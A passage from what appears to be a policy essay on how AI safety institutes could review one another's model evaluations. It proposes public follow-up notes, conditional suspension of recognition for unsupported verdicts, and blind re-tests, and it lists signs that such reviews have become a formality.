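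Public follow-up notes are the easiest change to make and need no new access. AISI's account of its security improvements is a good model, since it lists what AISI had promised, what it had done and what work remained. But AISI wrote that account about itself, and a sentence from an outside reviewer under each item would make such a note much more convincing.

**Refusing to rely on a verdict.** *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that institutes could recognise one another's safety evaluations. If they did, governments could suspend recognition of any verdict that reviewers rated "not supported" or that the host would not let them examine. The suspension should end automatically after a successful re-test.

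This is the strongest of the five measures and the easiest to abuse. A government could reject a foreign verdict to protect its own companies and cite safety as the reason, so the decision should follow from the published rating, not a separate political vote. Small countries would also struggle to replace a verdict from a large institute. The essay warns that institutes could become too dependent on partners who might stop cooperating after a political change. The network would therefore have to arrange a second tester before it suspended anything.

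If the network can do only a little at first, it should start with public notes and blind re-tests of downloadable models. Neither requires a developer's permission, and the results would show whether ratings are worth pushing for.

### Signs that a review has become a formality

Outsiders can check most of these signs without access to secret files:

- The host proposes the verdict for review, or the network keeps choosing models that developers have already withdrawn.
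- The report gives the model's brand name but no version or date, so nobody can tell whether the host tested the model that people use.
- No reviewer read a complete log or asked for a new test. The team may still have written a good description of the host's procedures.
- The report thanks the host for its cooperation but does not list the requests that the host or the developer refused.
- The same two institutes review each other in successive years.
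- The recommendations ask the host to "continue" or "further develop" its work, and none would have changed the verdict or the number of attempts behind it.
- The host's press release appears before the report, or the host announces a confirmation that the rating does not support.
- A follow-up note is months overdue and the network has not said so publicly.
- Every verdict passes. This sign needs patience, because even if one verdict in five were unsupported and reviewers caught every such case, ten reviews in a row would find nothing wrong about 11 per cent of the time. After 20 clean reviews the figure falls to about 1 per cent, and outsiders should ask whether the reviewers are still looking.
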